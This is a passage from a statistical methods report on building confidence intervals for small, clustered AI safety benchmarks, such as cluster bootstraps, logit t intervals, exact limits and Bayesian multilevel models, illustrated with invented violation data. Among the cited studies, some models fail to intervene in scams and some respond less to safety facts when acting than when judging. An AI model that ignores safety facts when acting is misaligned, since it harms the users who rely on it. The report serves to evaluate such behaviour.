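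$$\frac{SE}{\hat p(1-\hat p)} = \frac{0.141}{0.21} = 0.67.$$

The logit of 30% is −0.85. Subtracting and adding 2.365 × 0.67 gives limits of −2.44 and 0.75, which convert back to 8.0% and 67.8%. The interval extends further above 30% than below it, which suits a rate that is more likely to be underestimated.

The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that stays between 0 and 1, gives a similar answer. With the effective sample size of 10.5 instead of 40, and a critical value of 2.365 instead of 1.96, it runs from 9.1% to 64.8%.

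### Families of unequal size

When families differ in size, a factor of $G/(G-1)$ is no longer the right correction, because a large family pulls the average towards itself and so looks less deviant than it is. The bias-reduced estimator known as CR2, or the Bell–McCaffrey correction, enlarges each family's deviation according to its own pull. For a simple violation rate it reduces to

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_f \frac{r_f^2}{1-w_f}, \qquad w_f = \frac{n_f}{n},$$

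where $n_f$ is the number of scenarios in family $f$ and $r_f$ is the sum of their deviations from the overall rate. If scenarios really were independent with equal variance, this estimate would be exactly unbiased. With equal families it is the same as the 8/7 correction.

The degrees of freedom need adjusting too, because a variance estimate dominated by one family rests on less information than the number of families suggests. Calculated as if the scenarios were independent, they are

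$$\nu = \left[\sum_f w_f^2 + \sum_{f\neq g}\frac{w_f^2\,w_g^2}{(1-w_f)(1-w_g)}\right]^{-1}.$$

Eight equal families give 7 degrees of freedom. If one family had 19 of the 40 scenarios and the other seven had three each, there would be 3.3 degrees of freedom, and the t multiplier would rise from 2.36 to about 3.0. The true degrees of freedom are probably lower still when scenarios within a family are strongly correlated, because the large family then dominates even more.

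CR2 cannot fix a badly unbalanced design. An evaluator could instead average the family rates with equal weight. This restores seven degrees of freedom, but it estimates the rate for a typical family rather than the rate for a typical scenario. It is best to make that choice before seeing the results.

### Resampling whole families

The cluster bootstrap avoids formulas by imitating the act of collecting new families. For the invented data, the most common version, the percentile bootstrap, works like this:

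1. Draw eight families from the eight, with replacement, keeping all five verdicts of each. Some families will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the violation rate of the resampled benchmark.
3. Repeat thousands of times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the rates.

Across all $8^8$ (about 16.8 million) equally likely resamples, the percentiles are 5.0% and 57.5%. These limits are sensible because a resampled rate always lies between 0 and 1. But the interval is 52.5 points wide, a little narrower than the normal interval and much narrower than the t interval. The resampled rates have a standard deviation of 13.2 points, which is the clustered standard error without the 8/7 correction, and the interval isn't widened to account for estimating that error from eight families. When family rates are roughly normal, a percentile interval needs to be about 29% wider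 with eight families and 10% wider with twenty to match the t interval.

The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap uses the same resamples but chooses different percentiles. It first calculates the share of resampled rates that fall below the observed rate, here 48.5%. It then uses the skewness of the family rates to estimate how quickly the standard error grows as the rate rises. For model X, these two adjustments replace the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the 3.2nd and 98.2nd, giving an interval of 7.5% to 60%. The interval has moved up, as it should with skewed data, but it is no wider, so BCa still does not account for the small number of families.

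The studentized bootstrap is designed to make that allowance. For each resample, it subtracts the observed rate from the resampled rate and divides the difference by the resample's own standard error. The percentiles of this ratio replace the multipliers from the t table. This works well when every resample has a reasonable standard error, but with eight skewed families many don't. A resample that contains F7 once and otherwise only families without violations has a rate of 5% and a standard error of 5 points, so its ratio is −5. Enough resamples have ratios this extreme that the 2.5th percentile is −5, which makes the upper limit for model X 30% + 5 × 14.1 points, or 101%. In 0.4% of resamples, every family has zero violations and the ratio is undefined.

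### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every family in the sample and changes the signs of their deviations instead. It tests one candidate rate at a time, and the 95% interval consists of all the candidates that the test does not reject at the 5% level. To test a true rate of $p_0$:

1. Subtract $p_0$ from each family's rate.
2. Multiply each of these deviations by +1 or −1 at random, with one sign for the whole family.
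3. Compute the t statistic from the altered deviations, and repeat for many sets of signs.
4. Reject $p_0$ if fewer than 5% of the altered statistics are at least as large, in absolute value, as the real one.

For a simple violation rate with eight equal families, there are only $2^8 = 256$ sets of signs, so we can check them all instead of sampling at random. Inverting the test gives a confidence interval from 0% to 66.7%.

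The upper limit is close to the one from the logit scale. The lower limit is less useful because the test cannot reject a true rate of zero, even though the 12 observed violations rule it out. Four families have no violations, and changing the sign of a zero has no effect. The other four allow only 16 distinct sign patterns, two of which are as extreme as the data, so the p-value cannot go below 12.5%. With five families, the test can never reject at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. Drawing the multipliers from six values instead of two produces more distinct patterns but adds no information.

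The wild cluster bootstrap, which economists favour for regressions with few groups, also assumes that a deviation of any given size is equally likely to fall above or below the true rate. That is often a reasonable approximation in those regressions, but it is a poor one for a benchmark in which most families have no violations and a few consist almost entirely of violations.

| Method, applied to model X under judge A | 95% interval |
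|---|---|
| Ordinary interval, ignoring families | 16% to 44% |
| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | 2.3% to 57.7% |
| Clustered standard error × 2.365 (t interval) | −3.4% to 63.4% |
| t interval on the logit scale | 8.0% to 67.8% |
| Wilson interval, effective sample size and t multiplier | 9.1% to 64.8% |
| Percentile family bootstrap | 5.0% to 57.5% |
| BCa family bootstrap | 7.5% to 60.0% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 0% to 66.7% |

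No single data set can show which of these has the right coverage. That takes simulations in which the true rate is known.

### A Bayesian interval for clustered scores

Bowyer and colleagues ran such a simulation for clustered questions. They drew an overall rate $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then drew each cluster's own rate from a beta distribution centred on $\theta$. A parameter $d$ controls how closely the cluster rates gather around $\theta$, and the intraclass correlation is $1/(1+d)$. They drew $d$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the correlation averaged about 0.60, close to the 0.62 in the invented data.

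With small samples, the ordinary interval and Miller's clustered interval both missed the true rate too often. Only a Bayesian interval based on the same model had the right coverage at every sample size. To compute it, an evaluator draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their starting distributions, weights each pair by the probability it gives to the observed family counts, resamples the values of $\theta$ according to those weights, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The slowest of these calculations took Bowyer and colleagues about a fifth of a second.

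The method had an advantage in this test because it assumed the same distributions that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with overall rates concentrated in the middle or near either end, and with rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. Coverage stayed close to the target. But these checks didn't change the distribution of $d$, which an evaluator with eight families knows least about. I would want the interval recomputed under a second assumption about $d$ before relying on it.

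Bowyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data of this kind. They did not try a t interval on the logit scale in the clustered test. In a separate test of the difference between two models on unrelated questions, they found that t intervals had better coverage than normal ones, but judged them useless because they could be more than 100 points wide in very small samples. The t interval for model X is 67 points wide, so it could be criticized for the same reason, though less strongly. However, a narrower interval would be better only if it covered the true rate as often as its confidence level implies.

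### When there are no violations

If judge A had found no violations in model X's 40 answers, the ordinary and clustered standard errors would both be zero, and the t interval would be [0%, 0%]. The bootstrap interval would be the same, because every resample would have a rate of 0%. An interval on the logit scale could not be computed, because the logit of zero is undefined.

This outcome is not rare when failures are concentrated in a few stories. Suppose one story in ten makes a target model fail every variant, and the other nine cause no failures. The true failure rate is 10%, but a benchmark with eight families has a 43% chance of containing none of the stories that cause failures. Any method that relies on differences between the observed families then returns [0%, 0%], so its coverage cannot exceed 57%.

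An exact binomial limit avoids this by asking which true rates would make a clean result unlikely. If $k$ independent trials produce no violations, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate $u$ at which that had a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-u)^k = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

For 40 independent scenarios, the limit is 7.2%. Counting each family as one trial gives $k=8$ and a limit of 31.2%.

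The second limit holds however strongly the scenarios within a family are correlated, if the families are independent. If the overall violation rate is $p$, the chance that a family contains at least one violation is at least $p$, so the chance that none of the eight families contains a violation is at most $(1-p)^8$. This bound is below 5% when $p$ is above 31.2%.

The drawback of this guarantee is that testing five variants of each story does not lower the limit. An evaluator who knew the intraclass correlation could set a lower one. With a correlation of 0.62 and beta-distributed family rates, as in the model of Bowyer and colleagues, the limit would be about 18%. But the correlation cannot be estimated from forty zeros, so the 0.62 would have to come from a pilot or from other target models, and it might not apply to the model being tested. I think evaluators should report the 31.2% first,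 followed by any lower figure and the assumption behind it.

By the same formula, a benchmark needs 59 families with no violations to put the upper limit below 5%, and 299 to put it below 1%. Neither figure assumes anything about correlation within families.

### How the methods performed in simulations

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which accompanies the evalstats software package, contains the most detailed recent comparison of interval methods. Arawjo simulated small evaluations from a wide range of score distributions and drew small samples from the results of large benchmarks. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

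The simulations do not group items into families, so they do not directly test a cluster bootstrap. But when families are equal in size, each can be reduced to a single score between 0 and 1, and resampling those scores is the same as resampling the families. The simulation results for continuous scores between 0 and 1 are therefore relevant, with each family treated as one item.

| Method for the average of continuous scores | Coverage, 15 items | Coverage, 50 items | Coverage, 100 items | Lowest coverage in any setting |
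|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 86.2% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 37.4% |
| BCa bootstrap | 87.4% | 93.4% | 94.7% | 34.5% |
| Studentized bootstrap | 88.8% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 32.7% |
| t interval | 87.9% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 37.6% |
| t interval on the logit scale | 95.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 90.4% |

The first three columns average over all the distributions. The plain t interval covers only slightly better than the percentile bootstrap, even though its multiplier is larger, so much of the undercoverage must come from skewed scores near the boundaries. Computing the same t interval on the logit scale brings coverage close to 95% at every size. The logit interval had at least 90% coverage in every setting, including a simulated distribution that resembles a safety benchmark, with 70% of the scores at zero and the rest spread over low to middling values.

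Arawjo makes an exception for the smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each resampled score, and says it reaches 95% coverage on continuous data. That is true for differences between two models, but for a single average, coverage in the paper's results was 88.8% with 15 items and 94.4% with 50.

When all scores are identical, the logit interval is undefined, so the evalstats package uses an exact binomial interval, much like the limit in the previous subsection. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which excludes the invented benchmark if families count as items. Although none of Arawjo's results cover as few as eight, I would still report an interval for eight families, because readers who see only the 30% will probably assume a range much narrower than 8% to 68%.

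Confidence bounds based on the normal distribution can hold less often than intended, even with 40 clusters. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the rental-scam benchmark) tested joint bounds for ten planned claims, which are meant to hold for all ten at once in 95% of repetitions. In four simulated settings with no real effects, bounds based on the normal distribution did so in only 90.6% to 93.5% of repetitions. Bounds that used the t distribution and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the claims, were slightly too cautious, holding in 96.4% to 97.6%.

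Part of the shortfall comes from making ten claims together. Joint bounds use values further into the tails of the distribution, where the normal and t multipliers differ more. With 40 clusters, the normal multiplier is 1.96 and the t multiplier is 2.02 for a single two-sided interval, but they are 2.81 and 2.98 for ten intervals with a Bonferroni correction. Using the normal multiplier therefore makes little difference for an evaluator who reports one overall rate from 40 families, but it requires more care if they also report ten comparisons between models or ten categories of harm.

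### The percentile family bootstrap in practice

Percentile intervals are popular because they are easy to program and work for almost any statistic. Xu and colleagues used them carefully in their rental-scam benchmark, resampling its 20 families 10,000 times. For measures that are ratios, such as the share of interventions in which the model correctly identified what was wrong, they recomputed both the numerator and the denominator in each resample.

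With 20 families, the choice of method makes little difference for rates well away from 0% and 100%. Llama 3.1 8B stepped in to protect the user in 24.2% of scams, with a published interval from 13.3% to 37.1%. A t interval on the logit scale, using a standard error inferred from the width of the published interval, would run from about 14% to 39%.

Qwen2.5-7B did not intervene in any of the 240 scams, and its published interval is 0.0% to 0.0%. If each family counts as one trial, the upper limit is 13.9%, compared with 1.2% for 240 independent cases. The model clearly offers little protection in rental scams of this kind, but the data cannot show that its intervention rate is exactly zero.

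An interval can also depend on a single family without looking odd. GPT-4.1-mini raised a false alarm in one of the 60 legitimate cases (1.7%), with a published interval from 0.0% to 5.0%. The rate in each resample depends only on how often the family with that false alarm is drawn, and the upper limit of 5.0% is the rate when it is drawn three times. The bootstrap cannot represent a family with a different weakness that is missing from the benchmark. One of the 20 families has at least one false alarm, and the exact 95% interval for that share reaches 24.9%. This is a cautious upper limit for the false-alarm rate, since a family with one false alarm may also have two cases without any.

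Xu and colleagues also recomputed their results with each family left out in turn. Qwen's failure to intervene and Claude Sonnet 4.6's high intervention rate held whichever family was removed, while the results for Llama and GPT-4o changed more. For model X in the invented data, the same check gives rates from 20% (without F1) to 34% (without any one of the families with no violations). The check takes a minute and shows where the uncertainty comes from, although the range is not a confidence interval.

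### Resampling at several levels

When a benchmark has repeated runs as well as families, a bootstrap that resamples at every level counts some of the variation twice, although it looks more thorough than drawing families alone. This bootstrap draws families, then scenarios within each drawn family, then runs within each drawn scenario.

The observed family rates already differ partly because of which scenarios each family contains and how the target model happened to answer. Resampling whole families includes that variation, and resampling scenarios within each family as well counts it twice. For model X, resampling families alone gives a standard error of 13.2 points, while resampling families and then scenarios gives 13.9. The second figure is closer to the corrected 14.1 only because the double counting happens to offset the missing 8/7 correction.

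The double counting is more serious when scenarios within a family are less correlated. If the scenarios in the invented benchmark were independent, resampling at both levels would make the standard error about 29% too large on average. The resulting confidence intervals would be cautious rather than misleading, but this method would waste much of the data the evaluator collected.

Which levels to resample depends on what the rate is supposed to describe. If it is meant to generalise to new families, the analysis resamples whole families and leaves their contents intact. If the eight families are the only ones of interest, the analysis keeps all eight and resamples the scenarios within each. For model X, this second method gives a standard error of 4.2 points, or 4.7 after correcting for the small number of scenarios per family. Generalising to new families raises the standard error to 14.1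 points.

### Comparing target models on the same families

In the previous section, judge A's 10-point difference between models X and Y had a standard error of 5.3 points with paired scores and 17.3 without pairing. To get a confidence interval, we subtract model Y's rate from model X's in each family and treat the eight differences as a single sample. They are 20 points in F1, 40 in F2, 20 in F7 and zero in the other five. With seven degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 22.6 points. Treating the two models' results as unrelated would give roughly −28 to 48.

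This difference doesn't need the logit scale, because it can be negative and is far from its limits of ±100 points. Arawjo's simulations support using the plain t interval for paired differences between continuous scores. With 15 items, its coverage was 94.9%, compared with 91.7% for the percentile bootstrap. Both methods do better on differences than on single averages, probably because subtraction removes much of the skew.

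With eight families, though, the choice of method can change the conclusion. A percentile bootstrap of the same differences gives an interval of 2.5 to 20 points, which narrowly excludes zero. A resample shows no difference only if it contains none of F1, F2 and F7. The chance of that is 2.3%, just under the 2.5% that would bring the lower limit down to zero. With 10,000 random resamples, the lower limit would be 2.5 points for some seeds and zero for others.

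The wild cluster bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.25 for the hypothesis of no difference, compared with about 0.10 for the t interval. Only three families show any difference, so the bootstrap has only eight possible patterns of signs. I wouldn't claim from these data that judge A rates model X less safe than model Y. If the average difference and spread stayed the same, twelve families would be just enough for the t interval to exclude zero.

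Xu and colleagues apply the same logic to their paired comparisons, using the same draws of families for both sides. They found, for instance, that Llama 3.1 8B identified the problem correctly 7.5 points more often at its first intervention in a live conversation than when it read the complete transcript, with an interval from 1.7 to 13.3. Widening that interval by 10%, to allow for there being only 20 families, keeps its lower limit above zero, but an equally wide interval with a lower limit of half a point would then include zero.

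Paired intervals also assume that the evaluator chose the comparison before looking at the scores. The study of interactive agents described above shows the risk of choosing it afterwards. The best of three ways of organising an agent's work beat the standard one by 3.75 points on 40 tasks, but had no advantage on 40 new tasks.

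## Estimates for single families and models that pool them

A developer who reads that model X has a 30% violation rate will probably ask which stories cause the violations. In the invented data, each story has five verdicts from judge A, which is very little evidence about that story's violation rate.

### What five verdicts show about one family

The exact binomial interval contains every true violation rate that is reasonably consistent with the observed count. F3 has one violation in five, and its 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 71.6%. F1 has five in five, and its interval runs from 47.8% to 100%. For each of the four families without violations, the interval runs from 0% to 52.2%.

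These intervals describe the rate across all possible variants of one story. Correlation within families made the overall interval much wider, but it doesn't widen these, because the shared story is now part of what the evaluator is measuring. The intervals assume that the five variants are drawn independently from the possible variants. If three of the five differ only in a character's name, the intervals are too narrow. Even with independent variants, estimating one family's rate to within 10 points takes about 96 variants when the rate is near 50%.

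Naming the worst family adds a further error because the evaluator picks it after seeing the results. If all eight families had a true rate of 30% and every verdict were independent, the worst family's observed rate would still average 60%. With 20 such families, it would average 70%.

The families in the invented data clearly differ as a group, since the mean square between families is nine times the mean square within them. The evidence that F1 is the worst is much weaker. With a uniform prior on each family's rate, the probability that F1's true rate exceeds F2's is only 77%. A Bonferroni correction for the eight intervals lowers the bottom of F1's interval from 47.8% to 31.5%, barely above the overall rate. A better remedy is to write new variants of the suspect story and report the rate on those alone, because the selection of that story cannot have biased the new results.

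### A model with family and scenario effects

The exact intervals treat each family as if the other seven did not exist. The opposite extreme gives every family the overall rate of 30%. A multilevel model, also called a hierarchical or mixed model, falls between the two. For scenario $i$ in family $f$, with violation probability $p_{if}$, the logistic version is

$$\ln\frac{p_{if}}{1-p_{if}} = \mu + u_f + v_{if}, \qquad u_f \sim N(0,\sigma_F^2), \quad v_{if} \sim N(0,\sigma_S^2).$$

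Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $u_f$ is the family effect and $v_{if}$ is the scenario effect. The model estimates the spread between families, $\sigma_F$, from the data along with the other parameters. If the families look alike, $\sigma_F$ is small and the model pulls each family's estimate strongly towards the overall level. If they differ a lot, it barely changes the estimates. This approach is called partial pooling, and the pull is called shrinkage.

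Estimating the scenario effect $v_{if}$ requires repeated runs of each scenario. With only one yes-or-no verdict per scenario, as in the invented data, the evaluator can't tell whether a violation reflects a dangerous scenario or chance, so the evaluator drops $v_{if}$ and models the number of violations in each family.

The arithmetic is easier if the family rates follow a beta distribution, as in the model of Bowyer and colleagues in the previous section. With an overall rate $\theta$ and an intraclass correlation $\rho$, the pooled estimate for a family with $y$ violations in $m$ scenarios is

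$$\frac{y + d\,\theta}{m + d}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

The other families count as $d$ extra verdicts at the overall rate. For a family with five real verdicts, a correlation of 0.62 adds 0.6 extra verdicts, which have little effect on the estimate, while a correlation of 0.05 adds 19, which largely determine it.

| Family | Violations | Exact 95% interval | Pooled estimate, $\rho$ = 0.62 | Pooled estimate, $\rho$ = 0.2 | Pooled estimate, $\rho$ = 0.05 |
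|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 5 of 5 | 47.8% to 100% | 92% | 69% | 45% |
| F2 | 4 of 5 | 28.4% to 99.5% | 75% | 58% | 40% |
| F7 | 2 of 5 | 5.3% to 85.3% | 39% | 36% | 32% |
| F3 | 1 of 5 | 0.5% to 71.6% | 21% | 24% | 28% |
| F4, F5, F6, F8 | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52.2% | 3% | 13% | 24% |

Pooling moves the estimates for the most extreme families furthest toward the average, which counteracts the error of picking out the worst family after seeing the results. *Knowing When to Stop* compares full runs of 2,000 trials with the same runs cut off at an early stopping point. It pools the results from different settings in a random-effects model to adjust for multiple comparisons.

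Pooling also narrows the intervals. With $\rho$ fixed at 0.62, the interval for F1 becomes 63% to 100%, and a family with no violations has an upper limit of about 25%. These intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if the overall rate and the correlation were known, whereas a full Bayesian analysis lets both vary.

### An overall interval and a prediction for a new family

A Bayesian analysis of the logistic model produces thousands of draws from the posterior distribution, each a plausible set of values for $\mu$, $\sigma_F$ and the eight family effects. The evaluator can use the same draws to answer different questions:

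- For the average rate across families of this kind, simulate many new family effects for each draw, convert them to rates and average them. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these averages are the overall interval.
- For the rate in one new family, simulate a single family effect for each draw and take the percentiles of the resulting rates.
- For these eight families alone, average their eight estimated rates within each draw.

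Converting $\mu$ into a percentage gives the rate in the median family, which can be far from the average, so it is a mistake to call it the overall rate. If $\mu$ is −2 and $\sigma_F$ is 3, the median family has a rate of 12%, but the average is about 28% because a minority of families have very high rates.

The prediction interval for a new family is usually much wider than the overall interval, because more data makes the estimated average more precise without making the families more alike. With the beta version and a correlation of 0.62, a 95% interval for a new family's rate covers almost everything from 0% to 100%. Predicting the count is more informative. A new family of five scenarios would have about a 53% chance of no violations and a 15% chance of five. A developer can act on these probabilities more easily than on an average of 30%, since hardly any of the families have a rate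 near 30%.

### HiBayES and its small-sample examples

In *HiBayES* (2025), Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute proposed Bayesian multilevel models as a general method for AI evaluations and released an accompanying software package. They argue that partial pooling keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where methods based on the normal distribution become unreliable.

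In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Their statistical model estimates success rates of 47% for coding (44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%), close to the raw averages. Its overall estimate lies midway between the two. A plain average over all the items would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, and they regard that as an overestimate. But as with families of unequal size, the overall estimate measures success in a typical domain, while the plain average measures success on a typical item.

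The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The multilevel model detects the same differences as ordinary t-tests on two of them, and pulls each estimate slightly towards the average for its domain.

The third example is meant to represent scarce data. Four models attempt 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI agents, at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten repeats per task. Ten repeats is a small number for any one task, but the data set has 11,650 observations in all, and the estimate for each task also uses data from the others. The example therefore supports pooling across many sparse groups, but it provides little evidence about a benchmark with eight groups and 40 verdicts, which has much less data to pool.

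*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares these models with the cluster bootstrap, including when data are scarce. On an agentic benchmark, the bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed, while the multilevel model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive. This stability is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a prior strong enough to override the data would also keep them steady.

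In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as performing equally if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is unreliable for small families. Under it, F7, with an interval of 5% to 85%, would count as equivalent to a family with 20 violations in 40 scenarios, whose interval is 34% to 66%, even though F7's true rate could easily be 10%. An evaluator who wants to claim equivalence should choose a margin in advance, such as 10 percentage points, and calculate the probability that the difference between the two rates is smaller than that margin.

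### What the prior does with eight families

The usual objection to these models is that the answer depends on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues, in their examples with several domains, give the spread between domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. A spread of 0.1 would put nearly all domains between 26% and 34% when the typical rate is 30%. The coding and reasoning rates are much further apart than that, but with thousands of items the data easily outweighed the prior.

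Five verdicts per family are too few to override this prior. In the invented data, where F1 has a rate of 100% and the other four families have a rate of zero, the posterior scale of the spread would rise only from 0.10 to about 0.11. The model would estimate a rate of about 32% for F1 and about 31% for the other families. The overall interval would run from roughly 19% to 46%, which is almost the same as the interval we get by ignoring families. An evaluator who copied the prior from the paper's examples would undo the correction for clustering, and the software would not warn them.

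Weaker priors do much better. Bowyer and colleagues' prior has an average intraclass correlation of 0.60, and for model X under judge A it gives an interval of about 13% to 58% for the overall rate. The previous section recommended trying a second assumption. If $d$ has a prior mean of 10 instead of 1, the prior average correlation is only 0.20, and the interval becomes about 12% to 56%. The posterior average correlations are 0.57 and 0.45, so the estimate of how alike the scenarios in a family are still depends on the prior, but the overall rate hardly does. Estimates for single families depend on the prior more than the overall rate does, as the table of pooled estimates shows.

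Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection by saying that a prior is at least an explicit assumption, which other researchers can criticise. They also recommend prior predictive checks, in which the evaluator simulates data from the prior alone and judges whether they look plausible. Such a check would have caught the problem above, because a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 almost never produces results in which one family fails completely and four don't fail at all.

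The prior on the overall level needs the same scrutiny. Luettgau and colleagues use a standard normal distribution on the log-odds scale, which is reasonable for the success rates in their examples. For a violation rate, this prior implies 97.5% confidence that the rate is above 12% before any testing. If judge A had found no violations in 40 answers and the families hardly differed, the resulting interval would run from about 2% to 15%, and its lower limit would come entirely from the prior. A safety evaluator should use a prior that allows rates close to zero.

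Arawjo's software generally avoids Bayesian methods, but Arawjo concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in their favour. In practice, the choice of method for a small benchmark depends less on the school of statistics than on whether the evaluator will check a second prior.

### Mixed models in NIST's tests

Keller and colleagues tested mixed models on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier language models on three capability benchmarks. The mixed models and plain averages produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy, the expected performance on other items of the same kind, but differed in precision. In NIST's published comparison on GPQA-Diamond, the plain average had the widest intervals, a method that uses repeated trials without a statistical model had narrower ones, and the mixed model had the narrowest.

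NIST notes that this gain depends on the mixed model being well specified. The tests are also easier than the case in this report, because 22 models on established benchmarks give far more information about how items differ than one target model's answers to 40 scenarios.

Models that pool families can also show where the variation comes from. On two tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, a set of language models scored about 83% on average. Results on any single question were more consistent in the table task, but its questions differed more from one another. In a safety benchmark, variation within a scenario would call for repeated runs, while variation between scenarios would call for more scenarios. A plain average does not separate the two.

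### Misspecified models and failed convergence

The logistic model assumes that family effects follow a normal distribution, but safety results often have many families at zero and a few near 100%. Luettgau and colleagues found a similar pattern in GAIA, where agents tended to pass a task on every attempt or fail it on every attempt. They replaced the binomial model with a beta-binomial one, which gives each task its own success rate. They recommend comparing statistical models by how well they are likely to predict new data.

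Such comparisons can expose a bad assumption when there are hundreds of tasks. But several distributions will fit eight families about equally well, so finding no problem is weak evidence that the assumption is right. It is more useful to fit both the normal and the beta version and see whether the conclusion changes.

When violations are so rare that the data contain none, a mixed model fitted by maximum likelihood has no finite estimate of the overall level, because a lower value always fits better. The software may stop with a warning or return a very large negative number with a meaningless standard error. A proper prior prevents this, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior, as the example with 40 clean verdicts showed.

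Bayesian software can also fail to explore the posterior distribution properly. When the spread between families might be close to zero, the plausible family effects are confined to a very narrow region, and the sampling algorithm can get stuck or skip it. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains of samples and check three things in particular:

- There should be almost no divergences, which are steps where the algorithm's approximation broke down.
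- The statistic $\hat R$, which compares variation between chains with variation within them, should be close to 1.
- The effective number of samples should be high.

They also rewrite each group's effect as the spread multiplied by a standard normal variable, which often removes the problem. If the problem remains, the evaluator should discard the fit and use a method from the previous section, such as the exact limit based on counting families. A fit that passes every check can still be wrong, because the checks test the computation and not whether the prior was sensible.

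### Leaving out one family at a time

Leave-one-family-out analysis measures how much a result depends on any single family, and it does not require fitting a statistical model. The evaluator removes each family in turn and recomputes the result. For model X under judge A, removing F1 lowers the violation rate from 30% to 20% (7 violations in 35 scenarios).

| Family removed | Violations left | Violation rate |
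|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 40 | 30.0% |
| F1 | 7 of 35 | 20.0% |
| F2 | 8 of 35 | 22.9% |
| F7 | 10 of 35 | 28.6% |
| F3 | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| F4, F5, F6 or F8 | 12 of 35 | 34.3% |

Although their range is not a confidence interval, the eight recomputed rates do contain a standard error, through a formula called the jackknife. If $\hat p_{(-f)}$ is the rate without family $f$, then for equal families

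$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_f\bigl(\hat p_{(-f)}-\hat p\bigr)^2},$$

which gives 14.1 points, exactly the corrected clustered standard error.

The same check works for comparisons between models. Under judge A, model X's rate is 10 points higher than model Y's, and removing any one family leaves a gap of 5.7 to 11.4 points. Under judge B, model Y's rate is 7.5 points higher, and removing any one family leaves a gap of 5.7 to 8.6 points. Neither comparison reverses when one family is removed, so no single family explains why the judges disagree about which model has the higher rate.

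Removing one family at a time can miss the combined effect of two families. If both F1 and F2 were removed, model X's rate would be 10%. The check also becomes easier to pass as the number of families grows. With 43 equal families, removing one cannot move an average rate by more than 2.4 points, so a stable rate is nearly guaranteed. With this many families, the check is more useful for small effects, whose direction might still depend on one family.

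Chen and colleagues tested how a single safety fact affects six models' judgements and actions, and also varied how they asked for the action. When they presented the choice as a checkpoint decision, where nothing would be carried out, all six models became more responsive to the safety fact, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. When they limited the options to taking the proposed action or stopping, the change in responsiveness ranged from a 20.4-point increase for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to a 6.3-point decrease for Gemma-3-27B.

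Leaving out one of the 43 template families changed the sign of only one effect, that of limiting the options for MiniMax-M3. The full-data estimate of this effect was −0.4 points, with an interval from −3.1 to 2.3. The overall finding that models respond less to the safety fact when acting than when judging was stable.

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, used 36 families to separate how a model responds to relevant new evidence from how it responds to pressure from someone who wants a particular conclusion but adds no facts. Each family has one scenario and one proposition, such as whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The models report a probability, a verdict or a recommended action. On the probability scale, pressure moved Llama 3.1 8B away from the requested conclusion by an average of 8.6 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 13.8. This effect and the main effects on verdicts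 and recommended actions kept their direction whichever family Guo and Cui removed. The sizes of the effects varied, and Guo and Cui warn that the ranges they plot are not confidence intervals.

This check is also likely to miss a pattern in Guo and Cui's results. New evidence seemed to have almost no effect on Llama's probabilities, with an average shift of 0.6 points, but this was largely because opposite effects cancelled out. The model tended to move in the right direction in families where the evidence supported the proposition, and in the wrong direction in many families where the evidence opposed it. Removing one of the 36 families barely changes the average, but Guo and Cui could see the pattern by plotting every family's effect and marking whether its evidence supported or opposed the proposition.

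## Changing the judge's instructions

The intervals so far don't account for uncertainty in judge A's verdicts. In the invented data, judge A found violations in 30% of the 40 answers from model X, while judge B found them in 45% of the same answers. To measure how much the rate depends on the judge, an evaluator stores the target model's answers, changes one thing about the judge configuration and scores the stored answers again. Since the answers are identical, any change in the rate comes from the judge.

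The test takes little compute because the target model doesn't have to run again. Scoring 40 stored answers under 12 sets of instructions, twice each, takes 960 calls to the judge. The instructions are also the easiest part of the configuration to change. Swapping the judge model is a separate test. Suppose that judges A and B are the same model with two differently worded prompts.

### High agreement with different rates

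The simplest measure is the swing, which is the highest violation rate minus the lowest. For judges A and B it is 15 points. The swing measures how far the overall violation rate moves, but not how many individual verdicts changed.

Raw agreement is the share of answers that both judges label the same way. Suppose judge B finds every violation that judge A finds. Both judges then label 12 answers as violations and 22 as safe, and only judge B labels the other six as violations. They agree on 34 of 40 answers, or 85%.

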